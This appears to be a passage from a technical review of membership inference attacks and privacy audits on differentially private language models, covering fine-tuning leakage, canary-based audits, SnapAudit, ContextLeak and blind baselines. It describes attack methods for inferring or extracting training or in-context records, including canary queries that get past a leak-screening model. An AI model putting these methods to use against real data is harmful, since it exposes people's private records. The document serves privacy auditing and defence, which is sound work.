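The table below shows the average AUROCs for Pythia 1B. The last row is Min-K%, which uses only the least probable tokens and needs no reference model.

| Reference model | Distant data, ε = ∞ | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 | Close data, ε = ∞ | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned like the target | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
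| Base model | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| None (Min-K%) | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

All three attacks work on models fine-tuned without differential privacy. At ε = 8, a tester with only the base model would find almost no leakage and no reason to reduce ε, while a tester with the fine-tuned reference would find substantial leakage and a clear benefit from reducing ε to 0.1. Marek and colleagues take the second view and recommend privacy budgets of about 0.1 or less.

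The stronger attack also requires further records from the same private source to fine-tune its reference model, whereas anyone can download the base model of an open family. Marek and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker has direct access to such data and knows exactly how it was split.

The recommended budget also badly hurt performance in these experiments. At ε = 0.1, all 24 versions of Pythia 1B had a higher validation loss on their own type of data than the model had before fine-tuning. At ε = 8, only the results on dialogues clearly improved, with the loss falling from 2.75 to about 2.46. On GitHub code, every version was slightly worse than the original model, even without differential privacy. Small batches probably contributed to the poor results with differential privacy. The search allowed at most 64 chunks per batch, compared with about 518,000 for VaultGemma, so each update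 averaged the noise over few examples.

### Close and distant data

Marek and colleagues conclude that leakage increases with similarity to the pre-training data, even without any overlap. The averages for the seven Pile models, all with the fine-tuned reference, support this only in part:

| Model | Distant data, ε = ∞ | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 | Close data, ε = ∞ | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
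| Pythia 1.4B | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

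At ε = 8, close data had the higher average in six of the seven models. At ε = 0.1, distant data had the higher average in five, and only Pythia 1B followed the claimed pattern. The effect of distance is also hard to separate from other differences between the datasets, because there were only two distant datasets and one was barely further away than the emails.

The books allow a cleaner comparison because both sets come from the same source, but only one was in the pre-training data. For Pythia 1B, the two sets' average AUROCs differed by no more than 0.01 at every budget. This suggests that unseen text resembling the pre-training data leaks as much in fine-tuning as text the model has already seen. But at ε = 8, AUROC was 0.11 higher for the pre-training books on both Pythia 160M and GPT-Neo 125M, so the result may not hold for every model.

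### Adaptation methods

The same budget gave quite different AUROCs depending on the adaptation method. These are the averages for Pythia 1B with the fine-tuned reference:

| Method | Distant data, ε = ∞ | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 | Close data, ε = ∞ | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
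| Full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Head fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Marek and colleagues favour LoRA, which has the lowest or nearly the lowest score in every column. They also compared models of similar quality. On GitHub code, a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned model both reached a perplexity of 4.8, but the attack scored 0.60 on the LoRA model and 0.83 on the fully fine-tuned one.

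Whether LoRA leaks less than prefix tuning depends on the model. For Pythia 1.4B at ε = 8, the average AUROC on close data was 0.98 with LoRA and 0.68 with prefix tuning. Some of prefix tuning's low scores arise simply because the tuned model predicts badly. In both GPT-Neo models, private prefix tuning raised the validation loss above 11, which is worse than giving equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. An attack on such a model is bound to score close to 0.5. A more consistent result is that LoRA and prefix tuning leak less than full and head fine-tuning in most of the models.

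Prefix tuning also made the model reproduce fewer passages from its pre-training data, which private fine-tuning does not protect. Pythia 1B still reproduced about 430 of 505 such passages from the Pile after prefix tuning at ε = 0.1, compared with usually more than 460 after the other kinds of fine-tuning.

### Planted prefixes

The group also planted canaries, in the form of ten unusual tokens at the start of 1% of the fine-tuning records. The attacker compares the planted prefix with 256 alternatives and ranks them all by how likely the model finds them. The result is the canary's exposure:

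exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted prefix)

With 256 candidates, exposure ranges from 0 for the least likely prefix to 8 for the most likely. A model that has memorised nothing gives an average of about 1.44. This test needs no reference model. The averages for prefixes made of random tokens were:

| Method | Distant data, ε = ∞ | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 | Close data, ε = ∞ | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
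|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 6.71 | 1.76 | 1.61 | 7.41 | 1.63 | 1.41 |
| LoRA | 2.59 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 3.03 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Full fine-tuning | 6.33 | 1.60 | 1.59 | 5.98 | 1.56 | 3.74 |
| Head fine-tuning | 3.16 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 2.26 | 1.55 | 1.51 |

Without differential privacy, prefix tuning and full fine-tuning memorised the canaries far more than the other two methods. Differential privacy brought almost every average close to chance. The exception was full fine-tuning on close data at ε = 0.1, where an exposure of 3.74 puts the planted prefix at about rank 19 out of 256. Exposure was also elevated in this setting for prefixes made of rare tokens (3.09) and common tokens (2.69), but not for invisible characters (1.25). Marek and colleagues describe exposure at ε = 0.1 as close to random guessing and do not discuss this exception.

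### Scores above the theoretical limit

At ε = 0.1, no attack should have an expected AUROC above 0.525. With the fine-tuned reference model, 20 of the 24 scores for Pythia 1B are above this limit, and the score for full fine-tuning on GitHub code is 0.80. A true AUROC of 0.80 would require an ε of at least 1.39, about 14 times the stated budget. In seven of the 24 cases, the AUROC also rose when ε fell from 8 to 0.1. The limit applies to every attack, so the strength of RMIA cannot explain these results.

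The paper does not state δ, but a large δ is not a plausible explanation either. δ would have to be about 0.35 for the AUROC limit to reach 0.80 at ε = 0.1, and a model could meet that guarantee while revealing a third of its training records in full.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation, although the paper does not give the number of members and non-members. When the attack used the base model as reference, all 24 scores at ε = 0.1 were between 0.50 and 0.52. If both versions of the attack used the same test records, chance would have moved their scores by similar amounts. Random guessing would reach 0.80 with any regularity only if a test had fewer than ten members.

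Some models also leaked more at ε = 8 than without differential privacy. Marek and colleagues attribute this to settings that left the non-private model with a higher loss. Their loss figures support this for Pythia 1.4B fine-tuned with LoRA on the dialogues. The non-private model had a loss of 2.68 and an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 2.36 and 0.79 at ε = 8, so it had probably learned very little. But the explanation doesn't fit the seven cases in which leakage rose between ε = 8 and ε = 0.1, because the model at ε = 0.1 had the higher loss in all of them, which should have made it harder to attack. A difference in loss also couldn't raise a score above a limit that holds for every possible outcome of training.

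The reference model is a more likely source of the problem. The paper says that this model was trained on a different split of the same data, but not whether that split contained the non-members in the test. If it did, the reference model would predict the non-members unusually well, and the ratio would separate the two groups even if the target model leaked nothing. The results on German Wikipedia fit this suspicion. At ε = 8, fine-tuning barely changed the average loss, so the target had learned little about the format, and a better reference had little to cancel. Yet the fine-tuned reference raised the average AUROC from 0.51 to 0.67.

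Overlap of this kind would not explain all the scores if the reference model were also trained at ε = 0.1. Each test record would then be in the training data of exactly one of the two models, and their combined budget would be 0.2. The AUROC limit would be 0.55, which 17 of the 24 scores would still exceed. A reference model trained with a looser budget could produce any of the scores, but according to the paper, the reference and target models were trained in the same way.

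Related chunks could also weaken the guarantee. A long book or source file fills many 256-token chunks. If they all went into the same split, members and non-members would differ by book or file, and the guarantee for a whole book or file would be weaker than for one chunk. Fourteen related chunks would be enough to allow an AUROC of 0.80. This explanation is plausible for books and code but less so for the chat dialogues. Most dialogues fit into one or two chunks, yet three of their four scores at ε = 0.1 were 0.62 or 0.63.

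Searching for good settings also uses some of the privacy budget, because each trial trains on the private data. By simple addition, 14 trials at ε = 0.1 use a total budget of 1.4. The paper doesn't say that its ε includes the search. In practice, choosing settings by validation loss should reveal very little about any one training record, so this gap in the accounting is unlikely to explain the high scores.

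A mistake in the private training code is another possibility, and the canaries provide some evidence for it. Full fine-tuning on close data at ε = 0.1 gave unexpectedly high results in two very different tests, one of which used no reference model. However, all the planted prefixes in a dataset use the same ten tokens, so a model could learn those tokens from many records without breaking the privacy guarantee for any single record. That would normally produce more exposure at ε = 8 than at ε = 0.1, but exposure was higher at ε = 0.1. The head fine-tuning results are also hard to explain, since AUROCs were high at ε = 0.1 but exposure was normal.

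The paper supports only the loss-based explanation, and only for some of the comparisons with non-private models. The other explanations are conjectures. To test whether the reference model or the data splits affect the AUROC, one could run RMIA on the original Pythia 1B, which has not been fine-tuned on any of the records, with the same reference model and test set. Any AUROC clearly different from 0.5 would have to come from the reference model or from differences between the member and non-member texts.

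Some scores at ε = 8 are also doubtful. Gaussian noise at this budget, with δ = 10⁻⁵, limits the AUROC to 0.881, but five of the 24 scores for Pythia 1B are higher, and full and head fine-tuning of Pythia 1.4B scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on every dataset. The averages of 0.73 and 0.78 are therefore weak evidence of how much a correctly trained model leaks at ε = 8. The scores with the base model as reference are lower but easier to trust. They still show some leakage on close data, averaging 0.55 and reaching 0.66 for head fine-tuning on GitHub code.

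### Newer attacks

A fine-tuned reference gave very different results in another set of experiments. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) tested one alongside their new attack, ICP-MIA, in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They drew non-members only from a test set kept separate from the training and validation data.

ICP-MIA relies on the diminishing returns of training, since a model that has already trained on a record has little left to learn from it. To check this, Lu and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on medical questions and trained it a little more on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The loss fell by an average of 0.125 for members and 0.368 for non-members.

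An outside attacker cannot train the target model, so ICP-MIA imitates a training step with a prompt. It places an example before the record and measures how much this raises the probability the model assigns to the record's answer. The example may be a similar record from a public dataset, a reworded version of the answer, or the answer itself with some words masked. The attack tries several examples and keeps the largest increase, which suggests membership if it is small.

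On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct without differential privacy, the version of the attack that needs no public dataset had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.97 across three datasets, compared with 0.77 to 0.93 for an attack using only the loss. When the attacker could see only the generated text, an adapted version estimated the missing probabilities from the similarity of generated words and had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.94.

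For the private test, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using LoRA and DP-SGD:

| Attack | ε = 10 | ε = 50 | ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.508 | 0.508 | 0.512 |
| Min-K% | 0.518 | 0.519 | 0.523 |
| Fine-tuned reference model | 0.516 | 0.520 | 0.525 |
| SPV-MIA | 0.524 | 0.530 | 0.533 |
| ICP-MIA, no public dataset | 0.524 | 0.531 | 0.537 |

All the attacks score close to chance, although Gaussian noise at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would allow an AUROC of 0.92. The attack using a fine-tuned reference model reached only 0.516 at ε = 10. In experiments by Marek and colleagues, attacks of this kind on LoRA fine-tuning averaged 0.64 on distant data and 0.71 on close data, even though the privacy budget was stricter (ε = 8). The models and settings differ, but the gap is another reason to check how the earlier experiment chose its splits.

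The low scores are only partly due to privacy. The AUROCs hardly change between ε = 10 and ε = 100, which is more typical of a model that has learned little than of one protected by noise. The learning rate was low, at 10⁻⁵, and LoRA alone reduces memorisation. In a separate test without privacy, the same version of ICP-MIA scored 0.70 against a LoRA model. The comparison also lacks a non-private version of the 1B model, which would separate the effect of the noise from that of the other settings. Lu and colleagues rank ICP-MIA ahead of most other attacks under differential privacy, but its lead over SPV-MIA is at most 0.004. The standard error of a chance-level AUROC would be 0.018 even with 500 members and 500 non-members.

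SPV-MIA is an older attack that needs no private reference data. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023) prompt the target model with short pieces of public text and fine-tune a reference model on the continuations. The attack paraphrases the record and measures how much its probability under the target model drops, on the theory that a memorised text is more likely than its close variants. It then subtracts the same measurement for the reference model. On models without differential privacy, this raised the AUROC from about 0.7 for earlier attacks to about 0.9. The reference model depends on the private data only through the target's outputs, so by the post-processing property the target's privacy guarantee covers the whole attack. This reference model cannot introduce the kind of error that one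 trained on the test's non-members would.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, change how an attacker combines the evidence from single tokens. They compared the losses of a fine-tuned model and its base model on ten million tokens. On average, fine-tuning lowered the loss by 0.393 per token for members and 0.331 for non-members. A few tokens had far larger drops, but these were mostly technical terms and other features of the whole dataset, which became just as predictable in texts the model had not seen. When an attacker averages over the whole text, these tokens can hide the small difference due to membership.

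Their attack therefore slides short windows over the text and checks only which of the two models has the lower loss in each window. The score is the share of windows in which the fine-tuned model has the lower loss, combined over several window lengths. An extreme token affects only the few windows that contain it, so it can't dominate the score. On models without differential privacy, the attack averaged an AUROC of 0.839 over eleven datasets, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack. At an FPR of 1%, it found 14.6% of members, up from 5.2%. It needs only the token losses of the target and the base model, so the weaker attacker in the benchmark of Marek and colleagues could use it. That attacker's scores of about 0.51 at ε = 8 came from averages over whole texts, and counting windows might raise them.

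### Different leakage at the same ε

*Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that language models fine-tuned using DP-SGD with the same privacy budget (ε) can differ in how much they memorise. The differences depend on training settings such as the learning rate and batch size. Developers usually fix ε and then choose the settings that give the most useful model. According to the paper, this often makes the model memorise more.

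The learning rate can change how much a model leaks without changing ε, because it only rescales gradients that are already private. A model trained with a learning rate of zero would learn nothing and leak nothing, but its reported ε would be the same as that of a model trained at a normal rate. The budget only limits how much a model can leak, so two models with the same ε can leak different amounts.

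Marek and colleagues also found different AUROCs at the same privacy budget. In their main comparison, LoRA on German Wikipedia at ε = 8 had a perplexity of 15.4 and an AUROC of 0.59. In a separate search for the most useful settings, the same method and budget gave a perplexity of 14.3 and an AUROC of 0.77. On GitHub code, two LoRA models at ε = 8 had the same perplexity of 4.8 but AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.60. If the doubts about the reference model are justified, these AUROCs may be too high, but the gap between the two code models suggests that a developer can sometimes reduce leakage without losing quality. *Empirical Privacy Variance* proposes rules for choosing settings based on memorisation as well as usefulness.

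## Audits that plant test records

An audit is a membership inference attack designed to make leakage as large as possible, whereas an ordinary attack measures leakage from whichever records a researcher tests. The auditor invents records, called canaries, that a model should memorise easily, plants a random selection of them in the training data and withholds the rest. The auditor then measures the rate at which the attack flags each group and converts the two rates into a lower bound on the true ε. If the bound is higher than the ε that a developer claims, the claim is false. The exposure scores of Marek and colleagues also came from planted text, but they measure memorisation and do not give a lower bound on ε.

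### From error rates to a bound on ε

Solving the privacy limit TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

The matching inequality for "non-member" answers gives

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/(1 − TPR))

and the auditor can use whichever bound is higher.

Suppose an auditor plants 1,000 canaries, withholds 1,000 similar ones and fixes the attack's threshold in advance. The attack flags 30 planted canaries and 3 withheld ones, so the TPR is 3% and the FPR is 0.3%. With a negligible δ, the first formula gives a point estimate of ln 10, or about 2.3, and the second gives 0.03.

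Three false positives are too few to estimate the FPR precisely, so the auditor needs confidence intervals. The exact 95% binomial interval for the TPR starts at 2.03%, and the one for the FPR ends at 0.874%. Using these two pessimistic values, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least ln(2.03/0.874), or about 0.84, which would refute a claim of ε = 0.5.

The AUROC in this example could be as low as (1 + 0.03 − 0.003)/2 = 0.5135, about one standard error above chance, because the attack may rank all the unflagged canaries at random, including 97% of the planted ones. That AUROC alone would suggest an ε of at least 0.05, and even this bound would not hold after accounting for sampling error. But if the model leaked nothing, the probability that 30 or more of the 33 flags would fall on planted canaries is less than one in a million.

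In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, repeating each one between 1 and 50 times, and withheld 1,000 others. On Gemma-3-1B without differential privacy, Chen and colleagues' window-based attack had an AUROC of 0.514. But when Noor and colleagues prompted the model with the text that preceded each planted value, it reproduced 7% of the values in full, including 62% of those repeated 50 times. An AUROC near chance is therefore not evidence that leakage is negligible.

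The number of canaries limits how large a bound an audit can produce. Even if the attack flagged all 1,000 planted canaries and no withheld ones, the 95% interval for the FPR would reach 0.37% and the lower bound on ε would be 5.6, so an audit of this size could not refute a claim of ε = 8.

The intervals also depend on the 2,000 outcomes being independent. They are independent if each comes from a separate training run, but canaries in the same run share noise and can affect one another. Steinke and colleagues developed a method that gives a valid bound from a single run, which makes it practical to audit language models.

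### Canaries in fine-tuning data

In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this single-run method on models fine-tuned with DP-SGD. They generated 1,000 canaries and included each in the training data at random, so that about half were members. The attacker guessed the membership of 100 canaries. Under pure differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so a high share of correct guesses rules out small values of ε.

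Each canary consisted of a prefix and a one-token "secret". Panda and colleagues wanted a secret that the model would consider very unlikely unless it had trained on the canary, and compared five ways of choosing one:

- a random token, as in earlier work by model developers
- a token that is rare in the fine-tuning data (unigram)
- a token that rarely follows the one before it (bigram)
- the token that the model itself considers least likely after the prefix (model-based)
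- a new token, added to the vocabulary and used only in canaries

The choice of canary design matters a great deal even without differential privacy. At a 1% FPR on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attack found 49.6% of canaries with the best design tested, compared with 4.2% of random-token canaries. A developer who tested only random tokens would have concluded that the model memorised very little.

In the private experiments, every model had a promised ε of 4. The attacker could obtain token probabilities from the finished model but couldn't see its weights or any intermediate version. The attack used only the loss on the secret, with no reference model. These are the 95% lower bounds on ε for GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on restaurant descriptions (E2E) and on conversations (PersonaChat):

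| Data and method | New token | Bigram | Unigram | Model-based | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E, LoRA | 1.24 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| E2E, full fine-tuning | 1.04 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| PersonaChat, full fine-tuning | 0.84 | 1.29 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| PersonaChat, LoRA | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

New tokens gave the highest bound in three of the four settings. With new tokens and full fine-tuning on PersonaChat, the bounds for five other models ranged from 0.40 for Pythia-160M to 1.29 for GPT-2 XL. Panda and colleagues summarise their result as an audited ε of about 1 for a promised 4, and describe it as the first non-trivial audit of a language model under these conditions. (Their text also gives a bound of 1.01 at 99% confidence for full fine-tuning on PersonaChat, but their tables put it at 0.66.)

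Much of the gap between 1 and 4 comes from the audit method and is not a safety margin. Suppose every canary leaked as much as Gaussian noise at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ allows. An attacker who guessed on the 100 clearest cases out of 1,000 would be right about 89 times, and the bound would be about 1.5. The best results in the table are close to that ceiling. The audit also made too few guesses to detect a violation of the ε = 4 guarantee. According to Panda and colleagues, 100 correct guesses out of 100 would give a bound of 2.99 at 99% confidence, which is still below 4.

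The bound also depends on how the model is trained. In the main experiments, the model saw each planted canary about 100 times over 1,000 steps. When it saw each canary about once, over ten steps, the bound fell to zero, although the guaranteed ε was still 4. A bound of zero means the audit detected no leakage, but does not rule leakage out. The bound was also zero when the loss covered the prefix as well as the secret, and it fell from 0.84 to 0.63 when the prefixes were ordinary text instead of random tokens. With LoRA, freezing the token embeddings reduced the bound from 0.74 to 0.05.

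### SnapAudit

In *SnapAudit*, Xia, Liu and Xiong (2025) audited four private prompting methods: PoEtry and three from Wu and colleagues (the noisy vote, averaged embeddings and keyword selection).

The auditor prepares two sets of private examples that are identical except that one contains a canary in place of an ordinary example. The canary is an example drawn at random from the dataset. The attack is strong because the query asks the model directly whether the canary's text is in its context and tells it to answer "Yes" or "No". The model should answer "Yes" only when given the group of examples that includes the canary.

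Estimating the error rates precisely takes hundreds of thousands of trials, and each would normally require several calls to a language model. Xia and colleagues avoid most of this cost by separating the model's answers from the noise:

1. They run the system without noise 10,000 or 50,000 times on each set of examples and store the vote counts, embeddings or other intermediate results. At temperature zero, these are almost identical every time.
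2. They draw from the stored results and add fresh noise, 400,000 times for the Gaussian methods.
3. They apply the attack to the noisy outputs, calculate the TPR and FPR, and widen both to allow for the limited number of stored results and noise draws.
4. They convert the adjusted rates into a bound on ε.

The stored results don't depend on ε, so the auditor can reuse them for every budget. This cut the total time for five budgets by a factor of 4.3 to 5.5. However, the auditor must control the system and be able to switch off its noise. An outsider would have to attack the complete system each time, which gave lower and less stable bounds with the same number of model calls per budget.

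For the methods with Gaussian noise, step 4 uses a different conversion. It first calculates

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

and then finds the ε that matches this μ at δ = 10⁻⁵. In one example from TREC, three groups voted 1 to 2 against "Yes" with the canary present and 0 to 3 without it. "No" wins both votes, but noise can reverse the result, and it does so more often when the canary is there. With noise for ε = 4, "Yes" would win about 32% of the time with the canary and 8% without it. The ordinary formula turns these rates into a bound of only 1.4, while the Gaussian conversion gives the full 4. To use it, the auditor must already know that the noise is Gaussian.

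The following bounds are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an attacker who sees only the final answer. The first two methods answered queries using examples from AG News, and the other two used examples from SAMSum.

| Claimed ε | Noisy vote | PoEtry | Averaged embeddings | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 3.63 | 2.81 | 3.67 |
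| 8 | 7.88 | 6.72 | 5.61 | 6.62 |
| 16 | 15.06 | 7.65 | 10.97 | 7.67 |

Up to ε = 8, the bounds for three methods are close to the claimed values, so these methods can leak nearly as much as their guarantees allow. The low bounds for PoEtry and the keyword method at ε = 16 are probably due more to the audit than to the methods' protection, because both use the ordinary conversion, which cannot certify an ε above about 8.6 with 50,000 stored results.

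PoEtry shows that an AUROC for ordinary records can imply a much lower ε than an audit of the same method. On AG News at a claimed ε of 1, Romijnders and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.529, which alone would imply an ε of about 0.12. The audit recovered an ε of 0.76 at the same claimed budget. The earlier attack pooled many ordinary records, while the auditor fixed one record and chose a query that would reveal it.

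The embedding method was harder to audit because it publishes whichever public candidate is closest to the noisy average. The auditor tells the model to output one sentence if the canary is present and another if it isn't, and limits the public candidates to those two sentences. The attack works better when their embeddings are further apart. Embeddings of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, but "Yes" and "No" are only 0.7 apart. A search algorithm found two strings of nearly meaningless words about 1.5 apart, roughly three quarters of the maximum. The bounds in the table fall short of the claimed ε by a similar proportion, so the gap is probably due to the limited distance between the sentences' embeddings and not to extra privacy in the method.

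### Errors in the noise

For the table above, Xia and colleagues first had to correct two mistakes in how the original methods set their noise. They also audited the uncorrected versions, again for an attacker who sees only the final answer:

| Claimed ε | Noisy vote, original formula (TREC) | Averaged embeddings, one group, original sensitivity (SAMSum) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 3.10 |
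| 4 | 3.50 | 6.35 |
| 8 | 7.89 | 12.96 |
| 16 | 17.34 | 25.22 |

The voting method used a classical formula for Gaussian noise, σ = 2√(ln(1.25/δ))/ε. This formula adds more noise than necessary at small budgets but too little at large ones. At ε = 16 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives σ = 0.43, but the privacy guarantee requires about 0.49. Balle and Wang had already proved that the formula does not extend to large ε. The audit confirms that an attacker could exploit the error through the final answers, although few providers would advertise a budget of 16.

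The embedding method has a more serious error. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, the furthest that replacing one example can move the published average. The original method assumed a sensitivity of 1 because each embedding has length 1. But a replacement can reverse an embedding's direction, which moves it a distance of 2 and moves the average of T groups by up to 2/T. With one group, the sensitivity is therefore 2, so the system adds half the noise it needs, and the audit found a violation at every budget. With two groups the assumed value is correct, and with more it is higher than necessary.

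Xia and colleagues also planted a programming error to test the audit. They passed the variance σ² to a function that expects the standard deviation σ. When σ is above 1, as it is at small budgets, the mistake adds too much noise and does no harm to privacy, so a developer who tested only those budgets would have missed it. At ε = 8, however, σ is 0.85 and σ² is 0.72, so the system adds too little noise. The audit returned a bound of about 9.6, above the claimed 8.

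### ContextLeak

*ContextLeak* focuses more on canary design, comparing strings of 64 random hexadecimal digits, lists of rare tokens, and false statements such as "The sun rises in the west." The auditor either gives the model the canary's input and asks for its label, or tells the model to output a certain label if it has seen the canary. Hexadecimal strings worked best overall, and an automatic prompt optimiser improved the queries only slightly.

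The main tests used Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1, with 20 private examples divided into ten groups. They covered the noisy vote on two classification datasets and the averaged embeddings on two text generation datasets. The auditor saw the noisy vote counts or the noisy embedding, which a real user would not. The ε estimates come from the TPR at an FPR of 10%:

| Claimed ε | Estimated ε, lowest to highest | Highest expected value with Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
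|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54–0.87 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.91–1.23 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.41–1.72 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 1.95–2.16 | 1.87 |

Measured leakage rose with the claimed ε for every model and dataset, and no estimate exceeded the claim. But all of the estimates are higher than correctly calibrated Gaussian noise would allow at δ = 10⁻⁵. A larger δ or small samples could explain this. Most tests used about 100 queries, so an FPR of 10% corresponds to around five false positives. Because the samples are small and the estimates have no confidence intervals, they are better evidence that leakage rises with the claimed ε than of the exact ε.

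The estimates level off at large budgets, and *ContextLeak* attributes this partly to the privacy gained by splitting examples into groups. The choice of FPR is probably a larger cause. At an FPR of 10%, ln(TPR/FPR) cannot exceed ln 10 (about 2.3), however much the system leaks. Xia and colleagues audited a noisy vote that also splits its examples and recovered 7.88 of a budget of 8.

The audit in *ContextLeak* failed on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its auditor guessed correctly only 50% to 53% of the time at every budget, even with no noise. *ContextLeak* attributes this to small models following the queries poorly. With a simpler yes-or-no query, Xia and colleagues recovered nearly the whole budget on a model of the same size and generation. Someone who had seen only the weaker audit might have thought the system was more private than it was.

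*ContextLeak* also tested defences without a formal guarantee, such as instructions not to disclose the examples and a second model that screens answers for leaks. The screening model stopped a standard attack that asks for all the examples in the prompt, but it didn't stop the canary queries, because a one-word label that depends on the canary doesn't look like a disclosure.

### The objection that canaries are unrealistic

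An audit that plants test records, or canaries, containing invented tokens may not show how well real patient records are protected, because no patient record contains those tokens. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, argue that attacks are less plausible when the canaries contain tokens that could not occur in user data, and that canaries closer to the private data may better reassure people that records like their own are safe.

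Planted records are a valid test because a differential privacy guarantee covers every possible record, however strange. If even one leaks more than the claimed ε allows, the guarantee is false. Panda and colleagues add that the guarantee of DP-SGD holds for any fixed starting weights, so a developer can add new tokens to the vocabulary before training and remove them afterwards without invalidating it. They also point out that people who extract text from models recover whatever the model memorised best, so testing with records that the model memorises poorly underestimates the risk.

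This reply works when the aim is to check a guarantee, but the audited ε does not estimate the risk to a typical person, whose record will usually leak less than a canary. Some real records are also unusual, however, such as those of a patient with a rare disease, and an average over ordinary records is a poor estimate of their risk.

Realistic canaries can also be easy to detect. Mitchell and colleagues had a language model write emails at a high temperature, which makes it choose less likely words but usually keeps the text coherent. They planted 3,000 of these emails among the Enron emails used to fine-tune Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, and withheld another 3,000. In training without differential privacy, the generated emails were easier to detect than all the older types of canary, including repeated rare word pairs. Strings of random tokens did poorly unless they were repeated 30 times, perhaps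 because LoRA has too little capacity to learn them. The auditor can also read and repeat the generated emails freely, because they contain no private data.

Repetition changes which ε the audit tests. A bound from canaries planted ten times does not refute a claimed ε unless it exceeds 10ε.

The same caution applies to the private models tested by Noor and colleagues. At ε = 5, they extracted none of the planted addresses and phone numbers in 9,600 attempts across four models, and AUROCs at ε = 3, 5 and 8 were generally close to 0.5. For a value repeated 50 times, however, the formal guarantee at ε = 5 weakens to ε = 250, which is meaningless in practice. The observed protection must therefore come partly from the limits of the attacks or from how little the models learned. Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, fell from 79% to 47% accuracy on a three-way language task. Noor and colleagues warn that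 finding no extraction does not show that extraction is impossible.

Their AUROC for Llama-3.2-1B at ε = 5 was 0.453, more than three standard errors below chance for 800 planted and 1,000 withheld values. The planted values were probably a little harder to predict from the start, so the comparison could hide some leakage. Running the same attack on a model trained without any of the canaries would measure this difference.

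## Tests on pre-trained models

Most pre-trained language models have no privacy budget (their ε is infinite), so no theorem guarantees that an attack's AUROC stays below 1. Some tests on these models have produced AUROCs close to 0.5, and others more than 0.9. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose the non-members.

In an audit or a fine-tuning experiment, researchers randomly choose which records the model trains on. Companies that pre-train models on web text seldom publish a random held-out sample, and many do not disclose their training data at all. Researchers therefore assemble members and non-members afterwards, taking members from sources the model probably trained on and looking for similar texts it cannot have seen to use as non-members.

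### Balanced but mismatched test sets

A test set with equal numbers of members and non-members can still be invalid if the two groups come from different distributions. WikiMIA, a widely used balanced test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and its non-members from pages on events after the start of 2023. The non-members cannot be in the training data of a model trained between those dates, but anyone can sort most of the pages by looking for dates in the text, without using the model.

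A "blind" baseline can reveal such a mismatch. It is a classifier that sees only the texts and never queries the model, so on a matched set its AUROC should be about 0.5. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built blind baselines for eight published test sets. On every set, the baseline scored higher than the best published attack:

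| Test set | Measure | Best attack on a model | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
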